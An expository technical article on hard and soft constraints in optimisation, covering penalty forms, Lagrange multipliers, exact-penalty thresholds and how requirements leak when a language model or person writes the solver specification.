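# Hard and soft constraints in optimisation: when a specification written by a language model leaks

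## Hard constraints, soft constraints and leaks

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to choose the best option from a set of permitted ones. An optimisation problem has an *objective*, a function that scores every option, and *constraints*, the conditions an option must meet. The options that meet every constraint make up the *feasible set*. An *optimiser*, or *solver*, is a program that searches for the best feasible option. A delivery firm might choose routes and departure times, score each plan by its cost, and rule out any plan that loads a van beyond its capacity.

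A requirement can enter such a problem in two ways. A *hard constraint* is a condition every admissible solution must meet, whatever the gain from breaking it. A *soft constraint* is a condition that a solution may break at a price stated in the objective. A hospital has to put a nurse on every shift, and it may also try to spare the nurses who dislike nights. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, use that example to separate requirements from preferences, and they write the two like this:

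minimise f(x) + w·v(x), subject to h(x) ≤ 0

Here f is the objective and h(x) ≤ 0 is the hard constraint. The function v measures the *violation*, the amount by which x breaks the soft condition, and is zero when the condition holds. The *penalty weight* w sets the penalty per unit of violation. If there are several soft conditions, each has its own v and w.

*Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe, 2004) treats both hard and soft constraints as penalties added to the objective. The penalty for a hard constraint is zero when the constraint is satisfied and infinite when it is violated, so no finite gain elsewhere in the objective can make up for a violation. The penalty for a soft constraint rises at a finite rate as the violation grows.

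Hard constraints can leave a problem with no solution. Google's *Penalties and Dropping Visits*, part of the guide to its routing software, gives the example of a van with a capacity of 50 and three stops that together need 60. If visiting every stop is a hard constraint, no route satisfies it. With a penalty of 100 for each missed stop instead, the solver drops one stop and returns the shortest route through the other two, which is 55 units long. It drops only one because 100 exceeds the sum of all the distances between the stops, so dropping another would always add more in penalties than it saved in distance.

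A single field can determine whether a constraint is hard or soft. In Google's route-planning service, each shipment has an optional penalty cost. According to Google's *Cost model*, leaving that field blank makes the shipment mandatory. Any positive number lets the service skip the shipment when delivering it would cost more than the penalty. An explicit zero, which looks like the same instruction as a blank, makes the service skip the shipment every time unless another constraint forces the delivery.

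### What a limit costs

A one-line problem is enough to show how constraints and prices connect:

minimise (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1

Without the limit, the solution is x = 3, where the objective is zero. The limit excludes everything above 1, and below 1 the objective increases as x moves further from 3, so the solution is x = 1, with an objective of 4. The constraint is *active* because the solution lies on its boundary. If the limit were x ≤ 5, it would be inactive, and deleting it would not change the solution.

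If the limit is loosened slightly, from 1 to 1 + u, the best value becomes (2 − u)², or 4 − 4u + u². For u = 0.01 this is 3.9601, an improvement of about 0.04, or four times the loosening. The factor of 4 is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint loosens. The usual way to find it is to add the constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient λ, giving (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1), and find the λ that makes the slope zero at the solution. The slope is 2(x − 3) + λ, which is zero at x = 1 when λ = 4. An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero. Nocedal and Wright (2006), in *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard the objective pushes the solution against the constraint.

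The multiplier is the rate at one point, so it is accurate only for small changes. Loosening the limit by one unit improves the objective by 3, not 4, because the u² term offsets part of the gain. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that, for convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones) that meet a mild technical condition, loosening a limit by u never improves the objective by more than the multiplier times u, and tightening it by u worsens the objective by at least that much. In the example, moving the limit down to zero raises the objective from 4 to 9.

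Boyd and Vandenberghe explain why λ is called a price by imagining a firm with limited warehouse space that can rent more, or rent out what it doesn't use, at the same rate per square metre. If the limit in the one-line problem could be traded in the same way at λ per unit, the best choice would be x = 3 − λ/2.

| Price per unit | Best x | Objective | Paid for violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
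| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 | −6 (income) | 3 |

At a price of 2, the best choice is to exceed the limit by a full unit, and at 6 it is to stay well inside the limit and sell the unused allowance. A price of 4 is the only one at which trading gives no advantage over the hard limit, which is why economists call the multiplier a *shadow price*.

Most penalties used in practice give no reward for staying below the limit. They count the violation of x ≤ 1 as x − 1 when x is above 1 and as zero otherwise. With a weight of 2, the optimiser still returns x = 2, as in the first row of the table. Nocedal and Wright's *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* explains how the shape of the penalty determines whether a higher weight brings the solution back to exactly x = 1.

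### How a requirement leaks

The *specification* is the objective, constraints, penalties and checks that an optimiser works against. The requirement is what somebody needed. A *leak* occurs when the optimiser's solution scores well on the specification but breaks the requirement. Leaks have three causes, and one requirement from delivery planning can illustrate them all: every parcel must be handed over within the time window the customer chose.

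**The penalty can be too low**, so that breaking the condition gains more than the penalty takes away. Google's *Time windows* describes how a planner using its service can enter a window as fixed start and end times or as soft ones, with a cost per hour outside them. Google's *Example: Time windows* has one van and three parcels. Two customers expect delivery at around 18:00, and the third has a window that opens at 21:00. With hard windows and a penalty of 20 for skipping the third parcel, the service skips it, at a total cost of 81.28. Google then softens the windows, with a penalty of 2 per hour for reaching the third customer early. The van arrives at 18:07, almost three hours before the window opens. The penalty for arriving early is 5.74, and the total cost falls to 64.80.

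The alternatives all cost more. Skipping the parcel costs 20, and the van costs 40 an hour even while it waits. Running the whole route later in the evening would make the other two parcels late, at 2 per hour each. The charge for earliness would therefore have to exceed 4 an hour before the third parcel arrived on time, and the other two would then be late.

Google presents the early delivery as the better solution, which is right if the customer mildly prefers the evening, but the delivery is a leak if the customer is out until nine. The request and the schedule are identical in both cases, so no one can tell from the solver's output which has occurred.

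An **unfaithful formula** is a written constraint that permits what the requirement forbids. By default, a time window in Yandex's delivery planner limits when the courier arrives, not when the handover ends. Yandex's *Penalty for service outside of the time window* shows an order with a window of 9:00 to 17:00 and a 30-minute handover. The courier arrives at 16:52 and finishes at 17:22. If the customer's shop shuts at 17:00, that plan breaks the requirement, but the measured violation is zero, so the penalty stays at zero however high its weight is set.

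The fix is a formula that measures lateness at the end of the handover. Yandex has an option for this, and Timefold's *time windows and opening hours* describes separate fields for the latest start and the latest end of a stop. The start and end are easy to confuse, even in documentation. Google describes its lateness charge as applying when an event "ends after" the soft limit, but in the worked example, a drop-off that starts at 18:17:27 against a limit of 18:00 incurs a charge for exactly 17 minutes and 27 seconds. The 250 seconds of unloading are not counted.

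A **loose check** applies a weaker test than the written constraint. Suppose the planner has fixed the formula so that every handover must end by 17:00, but the script that accepts or rejects schedules checks only the average finishing time. A plan with one handover ending at 16:10 and another at 17:40 averages 16:55 and passes. If the optimiser's task is to produce schedules that the script accepts, it can return such plans however well the constraint is written.

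The causes can also occur together. Yandex's option corrects the formula, but the constraint is still soft, and Yandex tells users to adjust it through the lateness penalties. If those penalties are too low, the specification can still leak even though the formula is now faithful.

### Optimisation pressure

A leaky specification can produce acceptable solutions for a long time. Whether the leak affects the results depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how thoroughly the optimiser searches and how much a violation would improve the objective. These two factors call for different precautions.

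Take search first. In the one-line problem with a weight of 2, the best answer is x = 2, which breaks the limit. An optimiser that starts at zero, creeps upward and runs out of time at 0.9 will respect the limit anyway. Its good behaviour comes from the early stop and owes nothing to the penalty. Harder problems produce the same effect without any time limit. Nocedal and Wright give one with two variables:

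minimise (x₂ + 100)² + 0.01x₁² subject to x₂ ≥ cos x₁

The constraint turns a problem with a single solution into one with many local minima, near x₁ = ±π, ±3π, ±5π and so on. The two nearest zero are the best, but a search that starts near 5π and only moves downhill will tend to stay there. Similarly, a violation that improves the objective may lie at a minimum that one solver can't reach but a better one can. So if a weak optimiser finds no violation, that is poor evidence about what a strong one will do with the same specification.

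The gain from breaking a constraint can grow even when the search does not change. If we multiply the objective of the one-line problem by ten, the hard-constrained solution is still x = 1, but the multiplier rises from 4 to 40. Nocedal and Wright point out that multipliers always scale with the objective. If the penalty weight stays at 2, the soft-constrained solution moves from x = 2 to x = 2.9, nearly where it would be with no limit. The effect of a penalty weight therefore depends on the scale of the objective. For example, if a firm's drivers' wages double, every lateness penalty it set beforehand is in effect halved.

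### When a language model writes the specification

For most of the history of optimisation, specialists translated people's requirements into a form a solver could use. Language models now do part of that job, since they can turn a description in ordinary prose into working code.

The most direct form of specification is solver code. In *autoformulation*, a language model reads a description of a decision problem and writes out the variables, objective and constraints for a solver to run. In the method of Goel and colleagues, the model receives the description along with a formal grammar for optimisation problems, and returns a structured tree of the variables, the hard constraints, the soft constraints and their priorities. A program that uses no language model then checks the tree and compiles it into code for the commercial solver Gurobi. The language model decides that "must" means hard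 and "would prefer" means soft, and the later steps use that classification unchanged.

A model may also have to supply the penalty weights. Goel and colleagues took published nurse-scheduling problems with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100 and showed the model only the phrases "slightly prefers", "prefers", "strongly prefers" and "far more serious" in place of the numbers. "Far more serious" could mean a weight of 30 as well as 100. Eleven broken strong preferences outweigh one far more serious breach if its weight is 30, but it takes thirty-four if its weight is 100. How well models handle such wording has to be tested by experiment.

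In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The *reward* is the function that computes the score, and a language model can write its code too. A line that subtracts ten points whenever a robot drops a parcel is a soft constraint in the sense defined above, even if the person who asked for the code wrote that the robot must "never" drop one.

In each form, somebody states a requirement in words, but the optimiser works from code. The person who wrote "must" usually meant a guarantee, a condition that holds however much could be gained by breaking it. The code may instead contain a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh, or a hard limit in the wrong place. When a language model has written the constraint, does it act as a penalty or a guarantee?

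## Choosing the form of the penalty

The shape of a penalty near the limit determines whether it can return the same solution as a hard constraint or always leaves a small violation, whatever its weight. Minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, where the solution is x = 1 and the multiplier is 4, is enough to show the difference. Four standard forms of penalty can add this limit to the objective. Each form's weight has its own letter because a penalty per unit of violation is not comparable with a penalty per squared unit.

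### The quadratic penalty

The quadratic penalty charges for the square of the violation. The optimiser minimises

(x − 3)² + (ρ/2)·max(0, x − 1)²

where ρ is the weight, and the half only tidies up the derivative. Below the limit the penalty is zero and the objective still slopes downward, so the minimum can't lie there. Above the limit, write v for the violation x − 1. The slope of the total is then 2(v − 2) + ρv, which is zero when

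v = 4/(2 + ρ)

For ρ = 10, 100 and 1000, the violation is 0.333, 0.039 and 0.004. It shrinks about as fast as the weight grows, but no finite weight makes it zero.

Squaring makes the penalty for small violations tiny. Exceeding the limit by v lowers the objective by 4v − v² and adds a penalty of (ρ/2)v². At ρ = 1000, a violation of 0.001 lowers the objective by about 0.004, eight times the added penalty of 0.0005. Raising ρ to a million makes the penalty for that violation far larger than the gain, but a violation of 0.000001 then lowers the objective by about 0.000004 and adds a penalty of 0.0000005, which is the same ratio. At the limit, the slope of the penalty is zero while the objective is still falling at a rate of 4, so a small enough violation always lowers the total, however large ρ is.

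The same comparison of slopes gives a rule for the size of the violation. At the minimum, the slope of the penalty, ρv, must equal the rate at which the objective is falling. Close to the limit, that rate is the multiplier, so

violation ≈ multiplier / ρ

which predicts 0.4, 0.04 and 0.004 in the example. In *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, Nocedal and Wright derive the rule for problems with many equality constraints. It has an awkward consequence when several requirements share one weight: the largest violations fall on the constraints with the largest multipliers, which are the ones where the optimiser has most to gain.

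If a violation of 0.01 does no harm, ρ = 400 is enough. Much smaller tolerances need a larger ρ, which makes the problem *ill-conditioned*, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the objective also contains a second variable, as in (x − 3)² + y². Gradient descent, the simplest search method, moves downhill by a fixed multiple of the slope, which must be small enough for the steepest direction. At ρ = 10, a suitable multiple halves the error in y about every four steps. At ρ = 1000, the curvature is 1002 in x but still 2 in y, and halving the error in y takes about 350 steps. Nocedal and Wright note that more refined methods, such as conjugate gradients, also perform poorly. Their remedy is to solve with a modest ρ first, then use the answer as the starting point for a larger ρ, multiplying it by 1.5 if the last problem was hard to solve and by 10 if it was easy. They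 add that practitioners often solve only once, with a large weight, and that the result may then not be very accurate.

### The absolute-value penalty

The absolute-value penalty, or *ℓ1 penalty*, charges for the violation itself:

(x − 3)² + μ·max(0, x − 1)

Google's charge per hour outside a delivery window has this shape. Above the limit, the slope of the total is 2(v − 2) + μ, which is zero when

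v = 2 − μ/2

A weight of μ = 3 gives a violation of 0.5, μ = 3.9 gives 0.05, and μ = 4 gives zero. For larger weights the formula would give a negative number, which means that the total rises as soon as x passes the limit. The minimum therefore stays at x = 1, and weights of 4 and 4000 give the same solution.

A kink in the total at the limit, x = 1, makes this possible. The slope is −4 just below the limit and μ − 4 just above it. A function has a minimum wherever its slope changes from negative to positive, and here the change happens in a single jump, so every μ of 4 or more puts the minimum exactly at the limit. The squared penalty's slope changes gradually instead, so it can cancel the objective's slope of −4 only at some distance past the limit.

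A penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, minimising the objective plus the penalty gives the solutions of the hard-constrained problem. Nocedal and Wright prove that a penalty which depends only on the violation must have a kink to be exact. Such a penalty is zero when the condition holds and never negative, so if it is smooth, its slope is zero at the constrained solution. That solution can then minimise the total only if the objective is already flat there, and at an active constraint it usually isn't. A smooth penalty can be exact if it also uses the slopes of the objective and constraints, but it then takes considerably more computation to evaluate.

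### The exactness theorem

Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, give the conditions under which all this holds in general. Their result for convex problems is the stronger one. It assumes that the objective and the inequality constraints are convex, that any equality constraints are linear, and that at least one point satisfies all the inequalities with room to spare (the *Slater condition*). Add up the violations of all the constraints and charge μ for each unit of the total. Then a solution of the constrained problem is also a global minimum of the penalised problem whenever

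μ ≥ the largest Lagrange multiplier

where the sign of an equality's multiplier doesn't matter.

For a single inequality, the proof is short. Let x* be the constrained solution, λ its multiplier, g(x) ≤ 0 the constraint and v(x) the violation. If μ is at least λ, then for every x

f(x) + μ·v(x) ≥ f(x) + λ·v(x) ≥ f(x) + λ·g(x) ≥ f(x*)

The first step holds because μ is at least λ. The second holds because the violation is never less than g(x). The third holds because λ is the shadow price, at which trading the limit is no better than obeying it. In the one-line problem, x = 0 satisfies the limit strictly and the multiplier is 4, so the theorem gives the same threshold as the algebra.

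Whether μ equals the threshold or exceeds it can matter a great deal. Nocedal and Wright use the problem of minimising x subject to x ≥ 1, where the multiplier is 1. With a weight of exactly 1, the penalised total is 1 at x = 1, but also at x = 0 and x = −50. The constrained solution is a minimum, as the theorem guarantees, but so is every point that violates the constraint. With a weight even slightly below 1, the penalised total has no minimum, because it keeps falling as x goes to minus infinity. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, proves that in the convex case a weight strictly above the threshold removes the ties, so that the minimisers of the penalised problem are exactly the constrained solutions. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, shows that solving once with such a weight is enough. He also relaxes the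 Slater condition so that linear constraints need only hold, not hold strictly.

The threshold depends on how the penalty combines violations. Suppose three inequality constraints have multipliers of 4, 3 and 1. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the violations, a weight above 4 is enough. If it is proportional to the largest violation alone, the weight has to exceed 8, because the optimiser can gain from violating all three constraints while the penalty counts only one violation. Nobody knows the multipliers before solving the problem, so in practice the threshold has to be estimated.

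Without convexity, the theorem is weaker. It applies to a *strict local solution*, a feasible point with a better objective value than every other feasible point nearby. Such a point is a local minimum of the penalised problem for all weights above some finite threshold, provided a *constraint qualification* holds. Roughly, there must be a direction that moves away from every active inequality limit, into the permitted side, at a nonzero rate while still satisfying the equality constraints. Both parts of the theorem have consequences for leaks that are easy to miss.

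The more dangerous limitation is that the result is only local. An example in Nocedal and Wright reduces to minimising −5x² subject to x = 1, where the multiplier has a size of 10. An ℓ1 weight of 20 is twice the threshold, and x = 1 is a local minimum with a total of −5. But at x = 4 the objective is −80 and the penalty is only 60, for a total of −20, and further out the total falls without limit. No ℓ1 weight prevents this, because x² eventually outgrows any multiple of the distance from x = 1. An optimiser will therefore satisfy the constraint only if its search stays near x = 1.

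A penalty that adds the violation to its square fixes this problem. Han and Mangasarian allow any penalty whose slope at zero violation is positive and finite, and they give this sum as an example. Here, a weight of 10 or more on the sum makes x = 1 the global minimum. The linear part creates the kink at zero violation, and the squared part grows fast enough to offset the objective when the violation is large.

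The constraint qualification rules out problems like another example from Han and Mangasarian: minimise x₁ subject to x₁² ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ −x₁². The two curved regions touch only at the origin, so the origin is the solution, but no direction leads inside both. With an ℓ1 weight of μ, the optimiser settles at x₁ = −1/(4μ), and no finite weight brings it to zero. The penalty is linear in the violation, but near the origin the violation grows with the square of x₁, so the total behaves as it does under a quadratic penalty. The same can happen in simpler settings. If someone writes the limit x ≤ 1 as "max(0, x − 1)² must not exceed zero", the permitted values of x are the same, but the ℓ1 penalty is no longer exact.

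Eremin's *The method of "penalties" in convex programming* (1967) and Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (1967) introduced the idea of an exact penalty, both mainly for convex problems. It appealed to Zangwill because it reduces a constrained problem to a single unconstrained one, or at most to a finite sequence of them. Burke sees a precursor in the *big-M method* of linear programming, which adds artificial variables to the constraints and penalises them with a very large coefficient M in the objective, though he is not certain that it inspired the idea.

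The big-M method also shows how to use a kinked penalty with a solver that expects smooth functions. Introduce an extra variable z, called a *slack*, and write

minimise (x − 3)² + μz, subject to x − 1 ≤ z and z ≥ 0

Mangasarian shows that this formulation is equivalent to the ℓ1 penalty. Both of its functions are smooth, and z measures the violation directly. The terms "hard" and "soft" describe a formula's effect on the requirement. The code for this soft limit contains two hard constraints, so a reader could easily conclude that x can never exceed 1.

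An exact penalty has its minimum in the right place, but a search may stop somewhere else. With μ = 10, gradient descent that moves by a fixed 0.01 times the slope never settles at x = 1. From just below the limit, the slope of −4 moves it to about 1.04, the penalty moves it back to about 0.98, and it keeps crossing the limit. A larger weight doesn't reduce the overshoot, which depends on the objective's slope and the step size. At μ = 100, the return step goes to 0.08, and the search takes about twenty steps to cross the limit again. Shrinking the steps over time helps, as does using the slack form with a proper solver. Nocedal and Wright report that kinked penalties fell out of favour during the 1990s because the weight was difficult to choose, and that better rules for updating it have since revived their use.

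### The logarithmic barrier

A *barrier* works from the permitted side. It adds a term that grows without bound as the solution approaches the limit:

(x − 3)² − τ·ln(1 − x), for x < 1

The number τ sets the barrier's strength. Let s = 1 − x be the distance inside the limit. The slope is zero when τ/s = 4 + 2s, which rearranges to 2s² + 4s − τ = 0 and gives

s = √(1 + τ/2) − 1

At τ = 0.1 the solution is x = 0.975, which is 0.025 inside the limit. It does not violate the constraint, but it loses about 0.1 in the objective, which is the multiplier (4) multiplied by the 0.025 margin. For small τ, the margin is roughly τ divided by the multiplier, so it is smallest at the limits where crossing would improve the objective most. Lowering τ to 0.01 cuts the margin to 0.0025.

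The logarithm rises slowly. Even at a distance s of one millionth from the limit, the barrier term with τ = 0.1 is only 1.38. Its slope, τ/s, holds the optimiser back, and at that distance it is 100,000.

Every point the barrier method visits satisfies the limit, so whoever runs it can stop early and still have a compliant answer. An ordinary penalty doesn't guarantee this. But the barrier method has to start from a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and some problems have no such point. Google's overloaded van is one of them when every stop is mandatory. An equality such as x = 1 also has no interior, so solvers treat equalities separately. Boyd and Vandenberghe's slides for *Convex Optimization* assume a strictly feasible point and add "phase I" methods for finding one.

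The barrier is undefined outside the feasible set, because the logarithm of a negative number has no real value. The formula therefore cannot rank x = 1.1 above x = 5, although most people with a requirement would much prefer the smaller breach. An optimiser can also leave the feasible set by accident. From x = 0.8 with τ = 0.1, a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 lands at x = 1.19, past the boundary, even though the barrier rises to infinity there. To guarantee that x stays feasible, a solver needs both the barrier and a check that shortens any step that would cross the boundary.

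Barriers have the same numerical problem as quadratic penalties. In the example, the curvature at the solution rises from about 170 at τ = 0.1 to about 16,000 at τ = 0.001. Barrier methods were a standard tool in the 1960s, but the mathematician Margaret Wright recalls in the Simons Foundation's *Margaret Wright* (2014) that they were in decline by the 1970s, largely because of provable ill-conditioning. They later returned in a more sophisticated form, and Wright's *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (2005) calls interior methods a pervasive feature of the field. These methods solve a sequence of barrier problems with smaller and smaller τ, starting each from the last answer. The lecture notes *Interior Point Methods* describe them as the basis of modern solvers for linear, quadratic and general convex problems. Ill-conditioning is therefore a much weaker objection to a barrier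 inside a well-built convex solver than to one written into an objective function by hand.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The quadratic penalty fails because it has no slope at the limit. The *augmented Lagrangian* method supplies the missing slope by adding a price per unit, and then learns the right price from the violations it observes. Near and above the limit, the optimiser minimises

(x − 3)² + ℓ(x − 1) + (ρ/2)(x − 1)²

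where ℓ is the current estimate of the multiplier. With v = x − 1 as before, the slope is 2(v − 2) + ℓ + ρv, so

v = (4 − ℓ)/(2 + ρ)

The numerator was 4 and is now the error in the estimate, so if ℓ were exactly 4, the violation would be zero at any ρ.

The method finds ℓ in rounds. After each solution, it replaces ℓ with ℓ + ρv. The justification is the balance of slopes again: the price and the penalty together pushed back with a force of ℓ + ρv, which matched the objective's pull at that point, so the sum is a better estimate of the multiplier than ℓ alone. With ρ = 10 and a first estimate of zero, the rounds go like this:

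| Round | Estimate ℓ | Violation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 3.333 |
| 2 | 3.333 | 0.056 | 3.889 |
| 3 | 3.889 | 0.009 | 3.981 |

The first round is just the quadratic penalty. Each later round divides the violation by six, and a fourth round would reduce it to 0.0015. A quadratic penalty alone would need ρ ≈ 2,600 to match that.

The update can also be seen as tightening the limit to compensate for the quadratic penalty's systematic error, rather than removing that error. Up to a constant, the linear term ℓ(x − 1) and the squared term combine into (ρ/2)(x − 1 + ℓ/ρ)², a quadratic penalty on a limit of 1 − ℓ/ρ. When ℓ reaches 4 and ρ is 10, the method penalises x for exceeding 0.6. The optimiser overshoots this limit by 0.4, as it always does under a quadratic penalty, and lands on 1.

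Since the real limit is an inequality, the penalty has to switch off when x is far enough inside it, and the estimate must never become negative. If the limit were x ≤ 5, which is inactive, an estimate that started at 4 would drop to zero after one round and stay there.

The squared term is still necessary when the multiplier is exact. In the problem of minimising −5x² subject to x = 1, the correct multiplier makes the sum of the objective and the multiplier term flat at x = 1, but the curve bends downward, so the point is a maximum. Adding a quadratic penalty with ρ above 10 turns it into a minimum. Nocedal and Wright prove more generally that, with the exact multiplier and suitable regularity conditions, every ρ above some finite value makes the constrained solution a strict local minimum. They also show that close to the solution, the remaining error is at most proportional to the error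 in the multiplier divided by ρ, so a more accurate multiplier or a larger ρ improves the answer. In one of their examples, where the solution is (−1, −1), a quadratic penalty with a weight of 1 returns roughly (−1.1, −1.1). Adding a multiplier estimate of 0.4, when the true size is 0.5, brings that to about (−1.02, −1.02) at the same weight.

Hestenes and Powell proposed the augmented Lagrangian method, and training procedures for neural networks have since borrowed its multiplier update. LANCELOT, a well-known implementation, checks the violation after each round. If the violation has fallen enough, the program updates the multipliers and leaves the penalty weight alone. Otherwise, it multiplies the weight by 100. *A Globally Convergent Augmented Lagrangian Algorithm for Optimization with General Constraints* (Conn, Gould and Toint, 1991) proves global convergence for methods of this kind.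 This means that they converge even from remote starting points, though not necessarily to the best solution overall, and they may violate the constraints along the way. In the example, every round ends slightly above the limit, and a user who stops after three rounds has a violation of 0.009.

For the one-line problem, the forms compare as follows:

| Form | Violation at the optimum | Requirements | Numerical cost |
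|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | 4/(2 + ρ), never zero | A weight large enough for the tolerance | Smooth, but ill-conditioned at large ρ |
| Absolute-value penalty | 2 − μ/2 below μ = 4, zero from 4 upwards | A weight above the largest multiplier, and a constraint qualification | A kink, which calls for slack variables or a special solver |
| Logarithmic barrier | None; stops about τ/4 inside the limit | A strictly feasible start, and a check on every step | Ill-conditioned at small τ, which interior-point solvers manage well |
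| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.333, 0.056, 0.009 over three rounds at ρ = 10, tending to zero | Repeated solutions, and ρ above a threshold if the problem is not convex | Several smooth problems at a moderate weight |

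## Setting the weight, and recognising when no weight is enough

Someone who writes "subtract ten points for each late parcel" has to choose the ten before solving the problem. The threshold for an exact penalty depends on multipliers that are still unknown at that point. Some problems allow a safe estimate. In others, a weight that is large enough near the solution is too small further away, and in a few no finite weight works.

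### Measuring the threshold

The earlier example with multipliers of 4, 3 and 1 showed that the threshold depends on how a penalty combines several violations. In every case, small violations v₁, v₂ and v₃ improve the objective by about 4v₁ + 3v₂ + v₃, while the penalty adds μ times their combined size. The penalty must exceed the improvement even for the pattern of violations that improves the objective most for its combined size.

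| How the penalty measures size | Most profitable pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the violations | Break only the first constraint | 4, the largest multiplier |
| Largest violation | Break all three equally | 8, the sum of the multipliers |
| √(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²) | Break them in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1 | 5.1, which is √(4² + 3² + 1²) |

Mathematicians call each of these measures of size a *norm*. The threshold is the *dual norm* of the multipliers, the largest gain possible from violations whose total size is one. Burke proves the convex exactness result in this general form, so it covers any norm.

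Each constraint can have its own weight. Burke credits Dimitri Bertsekas with the condition that, for convex problems, the slope of each constraint's penalty at zero violation has to exceed that constraint's multiplier. Weights of 4.1, 3.1 and 1.1 would therefore enforce all three constraints.

Every weight also has units. Suppose that arriving late saves a delivery firm 60 per hour, or 1 per minute. If the code counts lateness in minutes, a weight of 10 prevents it, because the weight exceeds the multiplier of 1. If the code counts hours, the multiplier is 60 and the same weight is too low.

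### Estimating the threshold from a point inside the limit

For convex problems, any point that satisfies the constraints with room to spare gives an upper bound on the multipliers. At the price λ, no point does better than the constrained solution x*, even after selling its unused allowance. Let x̂ be a point that stays inside the limit by a margin s. Selling that margin brings in λs, so

f(x*) ≤ f(x̂) − λs, and therefore λ ≤ (f(x̂) − f(x*)) / s

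Consider the problem of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. At x = 0, the objective is 9 and the constraint is satisfied with a margin of 1. The lowest objective value the constraint allows is 4, so the multiplier is at most (9 − 4)/1 = 5, and its true value is 4.

The formula uses f(x*), which is as unknown as the multiplier. Any lower bound on the objective can take its place, at the cost of a larger estimate. A square is never negative, so zero is a lower bound here, and x = 0 then gives 9. The choice of point matters more when the lower bound is crude:

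| Point x̂ | Margin | Estimate using f(x*) = 4 | Estimate using f ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| −1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Points close to the limit give the best estimates when the formula uses the true optimum, but the worst when it uses the crude bound, because it then divides the bound's error of 4 by a small margin. A plan well within the limit can therefore be more useful for setting a weight than a better plan that barely meets it.

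Mangasarian proves the same bound for several constraints, with s as the smallest margin. The bound then applies to the sum of the multipliers, so the resulting weight is safe whether the penalty adds the violations or counts only the largest. Zangwill's earlier threshold had an extra 1 in the numerator, so it would be 6 instead of 5 for x = 0. If some linear constraint holds with no margin, both formulas divide by zero. Mangasarian gives a replacement for that case, but he says one of its terms may be hard to compute.

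The alternative is to adjust the weight while solving. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) describes both starting with a weight known to be sufficient and updating the weight by comparing it with running estimates of the multipliers. The right updating rule depends on the kind of problem. None of the published rules suited the random objectives in that paper, so it had to develop its own.

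### When the options are discrete

Many problems have no slopes to compare. A van either visits a stop or skips it, and a nurse either works a shift or doesn't. The rule for such problems compares whole options instead:

weight > the largest value of (f(x*) − f(x)) / v(x) over all violating options x

The weight must exceed the largest gain per unit of violation. Suppose x in the running example must be a whole number. The best permitted option is x = 1, with an objective of 4. Moving to x = 2 gains 3 for one unit of violation, and moving to x = 3 gains 4 for two units, or 2 per unit. Any weight above 3 is therefore enough, although the continuous problem needs 4.

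A squared penalty is exact here too. The smallest possible violation and its square are both 1, so a weight above 3 keeps the optimiser at x = 1. This works only because the options are far apart. If x can move in steps of 0.1, x = 1.1 gains 0.39 for a squared violation of 0.01, so the squared penalty needs a weight above 39. With steps of 0.01, it needs a weight above 399. The absolute-value penalty needs weights above only 3.9 and 3.99 for the same two step sizes.

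Checking every violating option usually takes too long. In *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem*, Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2023) prove that finding the smallest sufficient weight is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For problems whose constraints have whole-number coefficients, they propose a safe estimate, which is the objective value of any permitted solution minus a lower bound on the objective, plus a small amount. It is safe because a squared violation in such a problem is at least 1, so the penalty exceeds the most that a violation could improve the objective. On random test problems, this estimate gave weights about ten times smaller than a common rule of thumb, which sums the absolute values of the objective's coefficients.

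A weight above the threshold ensures only that the best permitted option has a lower total than every violating one. *A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) sets the stricter rule that every permitted option must have a lower total than every violating one. The difference matters if the solver may stop early. At a weight of 5, which is above the threshold of 3, the permitted option x = 1 has the lowest total, 4. But x = 2, which violates the constraint, has a total of 6, and the permitted option x = 0 has a total of 9, so a solver that has tried only these two will return x = 2. If x can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the stricter rule requires a weight above 8.

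### What an excessive weight costs

In theory, every weight above the threshold gives the same solution, but an enormous weight makes the search harder. Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh (2026), in *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization*, studied the problem of choosing exactly k points in a network so that as few links as possible join them. Many solvers change one choice at a time. To swap one point for another, they have to pass through a selection with one point too many or too few, and a larger weight penalises that selection more heavily.

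*Simulated annealing* accepts a step that raises the total by E with probability e^(−E/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the search. At a temperature of 5, it accepts a rise of 26 about once in 180 attempts, but a rise of 0.12 almost every time. These rises are close to the average weights that two methods produced in the experiments. A formula that guarantees the right minimum gave about 26, and an adaptive method that raised the weight only until the solver returned k points gave about 0.12.

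Simulated annealing with the adaptive weights found the best selection for all 270 networks. With the guaranteed weights, it found the best selection for 1.9% of networks using ten samples per network and 8.5% using a thousand. A simple greedy method without any penalty found it for 17.8%. The guaranteed weights did this poorly even though Kužel and colleagues had used the known optimum to make them as small as their formula allowed. A more robust collection of solvers still found the best selection for 97.4% of networks with the same weights, so the damage depends heavily on the solver.

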